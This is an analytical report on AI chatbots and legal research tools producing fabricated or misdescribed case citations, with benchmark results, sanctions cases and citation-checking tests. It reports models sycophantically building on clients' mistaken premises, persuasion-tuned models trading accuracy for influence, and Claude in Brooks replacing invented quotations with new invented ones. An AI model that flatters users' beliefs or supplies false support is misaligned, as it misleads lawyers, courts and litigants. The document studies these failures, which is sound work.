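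The models date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may more reliably follow the instruction to stop. GPT-4o's lead over the smaller GPT-4o-mini suggests that ability matters, but the much larger Llama-3-70B did barely better than Llama-3-8B.

### Building on the client's mistake

In practice, a lawyer who asks for support usually brings a client's story, which may be wrong. In the simulated consultations that Zhang and colleagues ran for DLawBench, an average of about 69% of the facts in a case were disputed, so a model that simply trusted the client would often be wrong.

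GPT-5.5 collected 84% of the relevant facts, but only 58% appeared in its final memo in a form that matched the court record. GLM-5.1 collected 77% and handled 50% correctly, and it asked only 36% of the follow-up questions the legal experts considered necessary. In the paper's example of a typical failure, the client believes an agreement is invalid, and the model asks questions that invite the client to confirm this, then writes the belief into its legal analysis.

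Results on the same cases were worse when the simulated client was withdrawn or deferred to the lawyer than when the client cooperated. This is worrying for people without legal training, who may not know which details matter or when to challenge the chatbot.

GPT-5.5 scored high for keeping its claims within what the consultation supported, but the consultation includes the client's own words. A memo could therefore repeat a client's mistaken story and still score fairly well on this measure.

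DLawBench cannot fully separate sycophancy from poor interviewing. A model may accept the client's account because it tends to agree with whoever it is talking to, or because it fails to ask the question that would expose the problem. Having the same model interview the opposing party in the same dispute would help distinguish the two causes.

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, the study with altered legal documents, Molfetta and colleagues found that medical models reliably benefited from accurate reference material, while legal models had difficulty distinguishing useful citations from misleading ones. The researchers argue that legal answers depend more on which authority applies and whether it is still valid. If so, a false citation in a prompt may do more damage in law than an equivalent error in medicine, because the model has less independent knowledge with which to reject it.

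*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* predicts that people without lawyers will run into this problem especially often, because they may describe their claims in everyday language or rely on popular misconceptions about the law. It argues that the most likely and most worrying result is that the model accepts a mistaken premise and builds on it. The other findings make this plausible, but the paper does not test it.

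### What persuasion does to accuracy outside law

A much larger experiment on political arguments suggests that asking a model for persuasive evidence can make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the United Kingdom take part in conversations about politics, in which 19 models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues. They measured how far people's opinions moved and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

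Each model received one of eight sets of instructions. The basic one was only to be as persuasive as possible, while others specified methods such as storytelling or moral arguments. The instruction to provide facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the basic instruction. One version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to provide facts and evidence, and fewer than ten under the other instructions.

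Hackenburg and colleagues also changed the models themselves. In one method, a model produced at least 12 possible replies at each point in the conversation, and a second model picked the one that seemed most likely to change the person's mind, whether or not it was true. Across the prompts and training methods, the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

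This resembles Steven Schwartz's request to "provide case law in support" more closely than most of the legal experiments do, because the user asks the model for material to support a position that is already set. Picking the most persuasive of a dozen replies also resembles a lawyer choosing which of a chatbot's citations to file. If the most persuasive replies are less accurate on average, this kind of selection will favour false claims even when nobody intends it to.

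But all of these models were trying to persuade someone, so the experiment compares more persuasive models with less persuasive ones and includes no neutral advisers. The drop in accuracy might also come from producing so many claims. Once a model has used the well-known facts, it may move on to ones it reproduces less reliably, and a lawyer who keeps asking for more cases could cause the same problem. Citations also differ from political claims in that a judge can look up a case and find that it does not exist.

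### The missing comparison

The experiments on law differ in whether the model had to take a side, whether suitable authority was available, and whether the model could invent authority.

| Study | Did the model argue for one side? | Was suitable authority available? | Could it invent an authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, in some of the documents at least | Not reported | Yes |
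| Manrique and colleagues | Mostly no | Yes | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Not directly | Yes, but the model had to remember it | Yes |
| Demir | No | Removed from 31% of questions | No, it chose from a list |
| Zhang, Gray and colleagues | Yes, for both sides in turn | Missing from a third of the sets | It could invent shared facts |
| DLawBench | It advised one party | Not the focus of the test | Yes, but the scores do not count this |

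Comparing results across studies does not reliably show whether plain questions or requests for advocacy cause more false citations. About half of the norms in the Colombian answers to plain questions were wrong or non-existent, while GPT-5.1 invented only 6.57% of its citations in US legal documents. This difference is more likely to exist because the models were trained on less text about Colombian law, and because Manrique and colleagues counted real but irrelevant norms as errors while Liu and colleagues did not, than because of the type of request.

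The experiments also cover recent models unevenly. Demir tested versions available in October 2026, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, but gave them a list to choose from. Among the experiments that let models write citations freely, Liu and colleagues' drafting test stops at GPT-5.1, and the newest OpenAI model in *LegalCiteBench* is GPT-5-mini. The 6.57% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a chatbot would give a lawyer a fake case today, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

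## Why are real cases misdescribed even when the tool can search for them?

A search can give a language model a real case to cite, but the model still has to work out what the court decided and describe it. Commercial tools that search legal databases have often got this wrong.

### How a tool searches before it writes

Legal research companies have promoted retrieval-augmented generation as the remedy for hallucination. In this design, a search finds documents and the model then writes from them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) describes these two main steps as retrieval and generation.

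Suppose the tenant's lawyer from the earlier examples asks for decisions that excused a late claim because of illness. The retrieval system may convert the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and search the database for passages with similar numbers. It adds the best matches to the prompt with the lawyer's question, and the model uses both to write its answer.

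Magesh and colleagues compare search to an open-book exam. A model working from memory might give a plausible but wrong year for an obscure case, but it can copy the right one if the case record is in its prompt. Search therefore helps most with names, volumes, pages and dates, which models recall badly.

Whether a citation supports an argument depends on two things:

chance of real support = chance that the case exists × chance that it says what the answer claims, if it exists

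Suppose a model without search cites real cases 80% of the time and describes 75% of those correctly. Then 60% of its citations give real support. If search raises the first figure to 99% but the second stays at 75%, that share rises only to about 74%. Search should improve the second figure too, because it gives the model some of the court's words. How much it helps depends on which passages the search finds and how well the model reads them.

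### Where the support goes wrong

The search may return a case that only resembles what the user asked for. A keyword search can return nothing, but a similarity search ranks passages by how close they are to the question, so it usually returns something unless its designers set a minimum score. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a chatbot from the legal publisher LexisNexis, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge had decided. The researchers think the search probably matched the word "judge" and the plaintiff's surname.

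Legal terms can also sound alike but mean different things. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine," which concerns defendants who misunderstood the facts, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude," an unrelated concept.

The model may also mistake a party's argument for the court's decision. Judges usually summarise both sides before they rule, so an opinion that refuses to excuse a sick tenant will probably contain a paragraph on why the tenant thought illness should count. That paragraph may match the lawyer's question better than the ruling does. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research made this kind of mistake with *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a case about the online game *Second Life*. It wrote that the court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created, but the passage it cited described an announcement by Linden, the defendant.

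Sometimes the model reverses the holding. Westlaw's tool described *Robers v. United States* as holding that a lender who receives a borrower's collateral has got back part of the loan money, when the Supreme Court had held the opposite. For *Doo v. Packwood*, the same tool gave the trial judge's ruling as the result, although the appeals court had overturned it. Lexis+ AI cited *People v. Lopez* for a rule on vehicle searches that *Lopez* had abolished.

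A false holding can also be more specific than anything the court decided. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal judge in North Carolina went through a lawyer's brief citation by citation. The brief cited a real appeals decision, *Dow AgroSciences*, as rejecting extra evidence "where the issues were legal and policy-based, not technical." A distinction that precise would be useful in a brief, but the judge found no such premise in the opinion.

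Lastly, the model can make up text and attribute it to a real source. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist, apparently because its search had found a 1996 court decision on the subject. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5 was given the wrong page of a decision. The citation was meant to show that courts should read statements in context, but the page described competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation anyway, claimed that the page "explicitly" made the point, and added a supporting sentence that was not on the page.

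### How often did the legal tools get it wrong?

Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI searches articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not select the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned a particular place or a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a mistaken premise.

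Legal experts marked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it included a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool refused the question or stated the law correctly without citing anything. Another expert marked 48 of the answers without seeing the original marks, and agreed on 85.4% of them.

This definition is stricter than the ones some companies use. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues thought this could be true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. They pointed out that, by that standard, a tool would never hallucinate if it cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

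The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers. It follows from the other three.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI seldom gave a complete answer, and it looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI only if this is ignored. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which created more chances for a mistake.

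LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4 without search hallucinated on 43% of the questions. But the researchers had told GPT-4 to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. That instruction probably made it less likely to decline to answer, so some of the gap between GPT-4 and the tools with search may come from the prompt rather than the lack of search.

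The legal tools show users the documents their search found, so Magesh and colleagues could compare those documents with the answer and suggest what had gone wrong. Some wrong answers had several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply, for instance because it came from the wrong court | 38% | 23% | 34% |
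| The model reasoned badly or misread the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool, which often found useful documents and then misread them.

The low figures for sycophancy are the most relevant evidence on whether the demand for support causes these errors. The tools were more accurate on the 22 questions with a mistaken premise than on any other kind. One of these questions asked for a case showing that negligent government action can violate a person's right to due process, much the same kind of request that Steven Schwartz had made in *Mata*. Lexis+ AI replied that negligence is not enough and cited real cases to show it.

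The same study's figures don't support LLRX's use of it as evidence that AI often invents or misdescribes authorities when a user asks it to support an incorrect proposition. If Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 34 questions, sycophancy contributed to only about two of those answers.

Still, 22 questions is a small sample, and these were the only questions on which the researchers gave credit for a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant source. The tools also answered single questions rather than drafting briefs for a client. In an earlier trial, Ask Practical Law AI went along with a user who wrongly believed that Justice Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. The study does establish that these tools often misdescribed real law when the user had no side to support.

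### What do newer tests add?

Magesh and colleagues ran their tests between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after they tested the first. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution for this reason. The 17% and 33% figures show that search did not solve the problem in 2024, but they are a poor guide to today's products.

An October 2025 report by Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, has more recent figures. According to LLRX's summary, three legal tools (Alexi, Midpage and Counsel Stack) scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT with web search scored 80%, and a comparison group of human lawyers scored 69%. Accuracy fell by 14 points on questions that covered the law of many states. None of the three legal tools was in the 2024 study, so the report can't show whether Lexis or Westlaw has improved. Accuracy also differs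 from the hallucination rate, since an answer can be wrong because it leaves something out.

LLRX also describes a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, in which 127 law students did legal tasks with or without AI. Students who used Vincent AI, a tool with search, produced about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview without search wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations. The results are encouraging for search tools, but the trial measured the students' finished work, after they could have corrected the tool's output.

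Researchers have since begun to test separately for misdescribed authorities. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) checks whether the authorities cited in AI-written research reports on Chinese law exist, whether the reports describe them faithfully, and whether they apply. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) has a category for real sources that a model describes inaccurately or that don't apply. In its example, a model cites an article of the Chinese Civil Code on a married couple's joint property as if it covered their joint debts. The mistake would be easy to miss because the article number is real and the subject is close.

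### Real cases in three sets of filings

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (April 2026) is the clearest example of a lawyer misdescribing real cases after using a legal research company's tool. John Farris had pleaded guilty in Kentucky, and the trial judge raised his score under the federal sentencing guidelines for his leading role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, appealed the increase. A member of Howe's staff uploaded case documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, which produced a first draft. Howe said he then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges grew suspicious when they saw that the file he had submitted was named "CoCounsel Skill Results."

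Every authority in question was real, but three quotations were not in the sources cited for them. The judges searched for similar wording elsewhere and found none, so a mix-up was unlikely. The brief also misdescribed two of the Sixth Circuit's own decisions.

| Decision | What Howe's brief claimed | What the court had decided |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Washington* (2013) | The court reversed an increase on similar facts | The court upheld the increase |
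| *United States v. Anthony* (2002) | The court removed an increase because there was no evidence that the defendant had directed or supervised anyone else | The court removed the increase over a counting question that did not arise in Farris's case, and the defendant had conceded that he was a director and supervisor |

A search for helpful cases might plausibly turn up both decisions, since they come from the right court and concern the same sentencing rule. Each false description added what Farris needed and the real decision lacked. But the judges did not establish how CoCounsel came to use these cases or exactly what Howe's office had asked it to write. They cited a study by Magesh and colleagues to warn that even a trusted company's tools make mistakes, though that study tested two of Thomson Reuters's question-answering tools, not CoCounsel's drafting.

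Howe admitted the errors and accepted responsibility. The judges held that citing real authorities "does not absolve him," refused to pay him for the appeal, replaced him and referred him for possible discipline. A similar problem came before a federal court in New York in October 2026. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, Demir reports, the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

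In Illinois, one invented case led to the discovery of many misdescribed ones. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* describes *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, in which a judge fined a law firm $50,000 and one of its lawyers $10,000 in December 2025. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained that a key case in the defence's papers seemed "invented out of thin-air." The partner who drafted the passage, a lawyer with eleven years' experience, admitted using ChatGPT. The lead defence lawyer argued that this was only one citation out of 58 cases.

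The plaintiffs' lawyers then found fourteen places where the defence had cited cases that did not support its claims. The judge called these "non-existent quotes and fabricated holdings," not subtle differences of interpretation. Checking only that the cases existed would have caught one of the fifteen errors.

*Jordan* is weaker evidence than *Farris* about legal search tools, because the drafter used ChatGPT. It is also unclear whether all fourteen misdescriptions came from ChatGPT, since many lawyers helped prepare the papers.

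Amir Mostafavi, the employee's lawyer in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (California Court of Appeal, 2025), also used ChatGPT. He said he used it to "enhance" his briefs, which suggests that he had already drafted them. The judges found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were false. According to WisBlawg (2025), a law library's blog, the reply brief had many more false citations, and some of the cases did not exist. WSHB's *First Published Opinion on AI Fabricated Citations in Legal Briefs* reports that many of the real cases did not discuss the issue.

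*Noland* suggests that a user can receive false authorities without asking for any. A request to improve a brief may be enough, because a brief that quotes judges agreeing with each point looks stronger than one that only cites them. The version before ChatGPT's changes would show whether ChatGPT added new quotations or rewrote genuine ones. Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* reports that Mostafavi then ran the brief through Claude, Gemini and Grok, but the false quotations still reached the court, which fined him $10,000.

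### Which misdescriptions count as fabrications?

In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, decided in April 2026, Gabriel Gorenstein, a federal magistrate judge in New York, had to distinguish fabricated citations from other errors. Tricia Lindsay, the plaintiff's lawyer, had filed two briefs citing numerous non-existent cases, and Gorenstein fined her $2,500. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* reprints much of the opinion.

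Gorenstein counted a citation as fabricated only if he could not find the case by name, or if the case was not where Lindsay said it was and had nothing to do with her point. He left out otherwise correct citations with a wrong page or name. He also left out real cases on the right topic whose holdings Lindsay had "completely mischaracterized," though he called such citations "grossly misleading" and said they might deserve a penalty.

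Under this test, neither *Washington* nor *Anthony* would count as a fabrication in *Farris*, because both cases exist and concern the sentencing rule that Howe was writing about. But telling a court that it reversed a decision it had upheld could mislead the court as badly as citing an invented case would.

The narrow definition made sense for Gorenstein, who had to decide whether Lindsay had acted in bad faith. She had not explained where the citations came from. Careless reading can explain why a lawyer misdescribed a real case, but not why she cited one that doesn't exist. Gorenstein counted only the clearest examples, so he didn't have to settle how each mischaracterised holding had come about.

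Other definitions are broader. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* reports that in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the Sixth Circuit listed citations that did not support the lawyers' claims alongside more than two dozen fake ones. LexisNexis plans to label suspected hallucinations in court opinions, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) says the labels will cover "a fictional holding attributed to a real case." A count based on Gorenstein's test would leave out errors that a count based on LexisNexis's labels would include, so the two counts could not be compared directly.

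### Is this different from ordinary overstatement?

Lindsay told the court that citation errors "are not uncommon in complex litigation." She had a point, though it was a poor excuse for citing non-existent cases. Lawyers overstated precedents long before language models, as with the misleading ellipses Castel mentioned in *Mata*. Students who worked without AI in Schwarcz's trial also made errors of this general kind. The judge in *Jordan* remarked that the duties the lawyers had broken "precede by centuries" the age of AI.

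One difference is how much the filer knows. A lawyer who stretches a precedent has usually read it and starts from something the court wrote. Because he had not properly checked the draft, Howe told the Sixth Circuit that it had reversed a sentencing increase it had actually upheld. A lawyer who knew the real outcome would have had little to gain by misstating it to the court that decided the case. Similarly, before language models, someone generally had to make up a false quotation or copy a real one badly, but a model can now supply one without anyone intending to deceive the court.

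Even before AI, a lawyer could copy a misleading citation from someone else's brief without reading the case, but the original error would have come from a person who had some contact with the decision. A model can invent a new holding for a real case every time someone asks for a draft.

An increase in misdescription is harder to show. Charlotin's database includes 933 matters with misdescribed authorities, but nobody seems to have made a comparable count for the years before ChatGPT. Judges and opposing lawyers also check citations more suspiciously now, so they probably catch errors they would once have missed. The best evidence of a change in volume is how many errors a single document can contain. A lawyer in 2015 would probably not have written 21 false quotations into one brief by accident. Researchers could measure the change properly by checking every quotation and holding in random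 samples of briefs from before and after 2022, using the same method for both.

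## Why do checks miss invented support, and which checks catch it?

Checks usually miss invented support because nobody opens the cited case. A false citation can get past the drafter, an AI review tool, the lawyer who signs the filing, the opposing side and the judge, and each person may assume that someone else has looked it up. The people who caught these errors had generally compared the filing with the decision itself.

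### The drafter

*Lacey v. State Farm*, a federal case in Los Angeles, shows how two teams of lawyers can each leave the checking to the other. Jacquelyn Lacey sued her insurer, claiming it had denied or delayed coverage in bad faith, and the two sides disagreed over which internal documents the insurer could withhold as privileged. The judge had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to handle part of the case on the court's behalf.

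Lacey's lawyers came from two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates. Trent Copeland of Ellis George used AI to outline a brief and sent the outline to K&L Gates, whose lawyers worked it into the text. According to Wilner's sanctions order (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025), apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. The K&L Gates lawyers did not know that the outline came from AI and did not ask. Copeland said in a statement in the ABA Journal that he had used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini. The first two came from a legal research company.

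About nine of the 27 citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities did not exist. Wilner wrote that he "was persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the cases and went to Westlaw to read more. He could not find one of them, and another did not contain a long quotation that the brief attributed to it.

Wilner emailed the lawyers at about 4 pm on 14 April 2025. By about 6 pm they had sent a new version that removed those two errors but contained about half a dozen others. Their covering email said the two references had been "inadvertently included" and did not mention AI. He thought this resubmission was perhaps the worst part of the affair, because the lawyers knew by then that something was wrong with their research.

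Wilner struck the briefs, refused Lacey the documents she wanted and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He wrote that he had come close to including the false material in a judicial order.

### The AI reviewer

In *Brooks v. Lowe's Home Centers*, a personal injury case in Louisiana, the plaintiff's lawyer, Wilkins, had Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, write a brief. He gave the draft to a human law clerk, who found that Claude had invented quotations. Wilkins then told Claude about the errors, trusted it to correct them and filed the second version without reading it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) reprints much of Judge Jerry Edwards's order of 18 May 2026 in the case.

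Claude had replaced false quotations with other false ones. Edwards found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). He fined Wilkins $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but granted part of the motion.

The clerk's check worked, but it covered a draft that Wilkins never filed. Asking a model to correct a false quotation also asks it for new support, because the argument around the quotation hasn't changed. If the real decision contains nothing as helpful, the right correction is to delete the quotation and perhaps the point as well. It is unclear whether Claude could open the decisions. If it couldn't, its corrections were also guesses.

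Other lawyers have relied on AI checks with similar results. Steven Schwartz checked *Varghese* with ChatGPT, which wrongly confirmed that the case existed, and three AI reviews failed to keep false citations out of the filings in *Flycatcher*, a federal case in New York. A chatbot without a search tool can draw only on what it learned in training, which may also have produced the false case.

Wilkins told Edwards that "a human with a law degree" would in future check every citation and quotation just before filing. This is a better safeguard than the first mainly because of its timing.

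### The lawyer who signs

A signature under Rule 11 should mean that somebody has made a reasonable inquiry, but a lawyer can sign without making one. Rudy Renfer, then an Assistant United States Attorney, used an AI tool to draft the brief in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense*, which misdescribed a real appeals decision, and did not verify the result. The judge found that he had knowingly submitted fabricated quotations and misstated holdings. Renfer had legal training and a government employer, which the self-represented litigants in Charlotin's database lack.

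The signature means even less when the person signing did not write the filing. Peter LoDuca signed Schwartz's brief in *Mata* after reading it for flow and grammar. Local counsel, who file in their home court for colleagues from elsewhere, can end up in the same position. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a contract case in Mississippi, Judge Sharion Aycock warned against "serving as a rubberstamp when acting as local counsel".

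### The opponent

The opposing side has a strong motive to check citations, because exposing a fake case damages the filer's argument and credibility. In a 2025 case before the Louisiana Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal, the defendants identified three fabricated decisions in the plaintiff's filings. When a former client sued the law firm Baker Donelson for malpractice, the firm pointed out fabricated quotations, as well as cases that did not support the client's claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Memphis Law Firm Sanctioned Over Repeated Misuse of GenAI Tools* (2026).

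Opposing lawyers still miss many citation errors, or at least don't mention them. In Lifetime Well's dispute with IBSpot.com, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places where IBSpot.com's lawyers had quoted inaccurately or cited authorities that did not support their point or came from the wrong jurisdiction. The court delayed its order to show cause to see whether Lifetime Well's lawyers would file false citations too. They did not, but they flagged only one bad quotation. They may have spotted other errors and decided to raise only the clearest.

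In *Withers*, the lawyers on both sides cited invented cases. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Sanctioned Over AI Use on Both Sides in Federal Case* (2026) reports that all four lawyers failed to verify their authorities and that it was the court that raised the problem.

Opponents seem to check filings much more thoroughly once they are suspicious. In *Brooks*, Judge Edwards ordered two of the plaintiff's lawyers to explain themselves, and Lowe's then asked him to widen his inquiry. Mealey's *Lowes Wants AI Sanction Order Expanded To Entire Firm, Citing ‘Systemic Issues’* (2026) reports that Lowe's claimed its own review showed misquotation across the lawyers' whole firm. One of the lawyers responded that the judge should disregard this unsolicited input.

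### The judge

Judges have caught many false citations that everyone else missed. Barbier (2026) recounts in *Gentry v. Thompson* that a brief city lawyers filed for defendants in a New Orleans case contained nine non-existent citations. But a judge's check can fail too, with worse consequences, because a court order has legal force.

That happened in Georgia, where Hannah Payne, convicted of murder and other crimes, asked for a new trial. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to draft both her brief opposing the request and a proposed order for the judge to sign. The winning side commonly writes up the decision for the judge. In September 2025, the trial court denied Payne a new trial in an order that repeated false citations from Leslie's brief.

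Payne appealed to the Georgia Supreme Court. According to Court TV's *Court that denied Hannah Payne new trial cited nonexistent cases*, Chief Justice Nels Peterson told Leslie at the hearing that the order cited at least five cases that did not exist and at least five more that did not support the point they were cited for. Leslie replied that the trial court had revised the order she submitted. Peterson pointed out that her original brief also cited the nonexistent cases.

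Law&Crime reports that Leslie's proposed order was 37 pages long and the signed order was 33. If the difference reflects editing and not just formatting, someone at the trial court worked on the text closely enough to shorten it and still left the false citations in.

Land (2026), writing for the majority in *Payne v. State*, explains that the justices had asked Leslie about nine citations in the trial court's order. After the hearing, she admitted that she had not independently verified the AI-generated citations. She identified twelve more cases in her trial court briefs that did not support her points, and withdrew nine authorities from her brief on appeal.

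The justices vacated the order and told the trial court to write a new one without help from either side's lawyers. They also suspended Leslie from practising before them for six months. They had not yet decided whether Payne deserved a new trial, because they had spent their time on the citations.

When a lawyer drafts a proposed order, the judge doesn't have to turn the lawyer's claims into findings, a step during which the judge might have looked up the cases. The citations are already in place, written as the court's own reasoning. If the judge signs the order, it could also mislead later readers, who would find the invented case in a genuine court document.

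### Time and trust

Lawyers have given courts many reasons for not checking. In September 2025, the news site 404 Media collected explanations, starting from Charlotin's database, which then held more than 410 cases. It pulled the court records for dozens of cases in which a lawyer had formally explained or apologised, according to its description quoted in Pixel Envy's *Lawyers Caught Using A.I. Explain Why They Did It*. The summary on 404 Media's *Lawyers* page lists IT trouble, family emergencies, illness, assistants and poor judgment among the excuses.

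Some lawyers said they hadn't known about the risk. One lawyer in 404 Media's *18 lawyers caught using AI explain why they did it* said they were unaware that generative AI often fabricates legal sources, so they did not check quotations against anything more reliable. In February 2026, nearly three years after *Mata*, Louisiana lawyer John Walker said he was new to the tools and did not appreciate their limits, according to Law360's *Louisiana Atty Takes Responsibility For AI Usage Snafu* (2026).

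Other lawyers blamed a lack of time. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026) reports that Jason Greaves told a California judge he had drafted a motion with Claude because of "tight time constraints." Liu and colleagues cite three more cases in which lawyers gave this reason. The time AI saves partly explains the pressure, because a tool that writes a brief in minutes doesn't shorten the hours it takes to read the cases.

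Trust between colleagues is at least as important. K&L Gates's lawyers trusted Copeland's outline, David Schwartz in *Cohen* trusted citations that he believed came from a respected lawyer, and the trial judge in *Payne* presumably trusted a prosecutor. Such trust is often sensible, because no office could function if everyone redid everyone else's work. Two of the Georgia justices dissented from the criticism of Leslie's office partly because, in their view, a district attorney must be able to rely on her staff. But a colleague's research memo used to imply that the colleague had read the cases, and that inference is no longer safe when AI can generate an outline that looks identical.

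Lawyers offer these explanations when they are hoping for leniency, so they may blame haste or ignorance rather than indifference. The explanations are better evidence of what lawyers think a judge will forgive than of what happened. *Brooks* also shows that ignorance can't be the full explanation, since Wilkins knew that Claude had invented quotations in the same brief.

### Does wanting the case to exist weaken the check?

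A lawyer may read a case less critically when it helps their own side than when it helps the other side. This is plausible, but court records provide little direct evidence for it.

They do show that lawyers cited cases that helped their side without reading them, and that some ignored clear warnings. Schwartz, for example, could not find the full *Varghese* decision but relied on it anyway. It is only an inference that he would have been more suspicious of a decision against his client.

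In *Lacey*, the original brief stated that California courts are "especially skeptical" of broad privilege claims in bad-faith insurance cases, and cited *Booth v. Allstate*. When Wilner could not find *Booth*, the lawyers kept the sentence and replaced the citation with an Arizona Supreme Court decision. Wilner noted that this decision may have relied in part on California law. Even so, the lawyers seem to have looked for other support for the sentence before checking whether it was true.

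Haste and trust can defeat a check even when the person checking has no wish for the case to be real, though such a wish might make things worse. Rudwin Ayala did not check citations for routine points about motions in limine, where he had little reason to be desperate. The trial judge in *Payne* had no client. Lifetime Well's lawyers had good reason to hope that the opposing citations were false, but flagged only one. Wilner did find the invented cases persuasive, but that led him to look them up.

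An experiment could test whether lawyers miss false citations partly because they want the support. Researchers could give lawyers a memo with ten citations, two of them false, and tell half that they represent the side the memo favours and half that they represent its opponent. If the first group opened fewer of the cases in the same amount of time, wanting the support would be part of the explanation.

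### How well does software find false citations?

Software might do some of the checking when people lack the time. To test this, Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,300 excerpts. They took 1,000 from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors of their five types in half of them. The other 300 were language models' statements about what real cases had held, taken from the *Large Legal Fictions* study. When the researchers checked these 300 against Westlaw, only 42 were right.

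They tested models on 390 of the excerpts. In the main version, a model worked as an agent, choosing its own next step, such as looking up a citation in CourtListener, searching the web or reading part of an opinion. It kept a running note of which citations it had confirmed and could take up to 30 steps per excerpt. Here recall is the share of planted errors the system found, precision is the share of its warnings that were right, and F1 combines them as the *LegalCiteBench* score does.

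| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 with search | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.8) with search | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |

Search helped GPT-5 find many more errors, but it barely improved the quality of its warnings. The precision also follows from the other two figures, if the researchers averaged them in the same way:

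precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

About six in ten of GPT-5's warnings were false alarms, so a reviewer would have to look into each one. The reviewer would also have to check the rest of the brief, because GPT-5 missed about 16% of the errors.

In practice, a larger share of warnings would probably be false. Roughly a quarter of the citations in the full set contained errors, far more than in most briefs. If the 390 test excerpts had the same mix, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 40% of the correct citations. In a brief with 38 correct citations and two false ones, it would wrongly flag about 15 and probably catch both errors, so only about one warning in ten would be right.

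Claude Code's warnings were much more reliable, but it missed over a third of the errors. A busy clerk might prefer it, while a lawyer about to sign a brief might accept more false alarms to miss fewer errors.

The type of error matters a great deal.

| Error | Found by GPT-5 with search | Found by Gemini 2.5 Flash with search |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 100% |
| Case name mismatch | 100% | 100% |
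| Verbatim misquote | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Content misrepresentation | 83.2% | 60.3% |
| Incorrect pincite | 52.8% | 18.9% |

The perfect scores for non-existent citations warrant some caution because Liu and colleagues created these citations by combining names of law reports that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", with random numbers. An invention like *Varghese* is more convincing and more closely resembles a case name mismatch, because a real decision appears on the cited page. GPT-5 also found all the case name mismatches.

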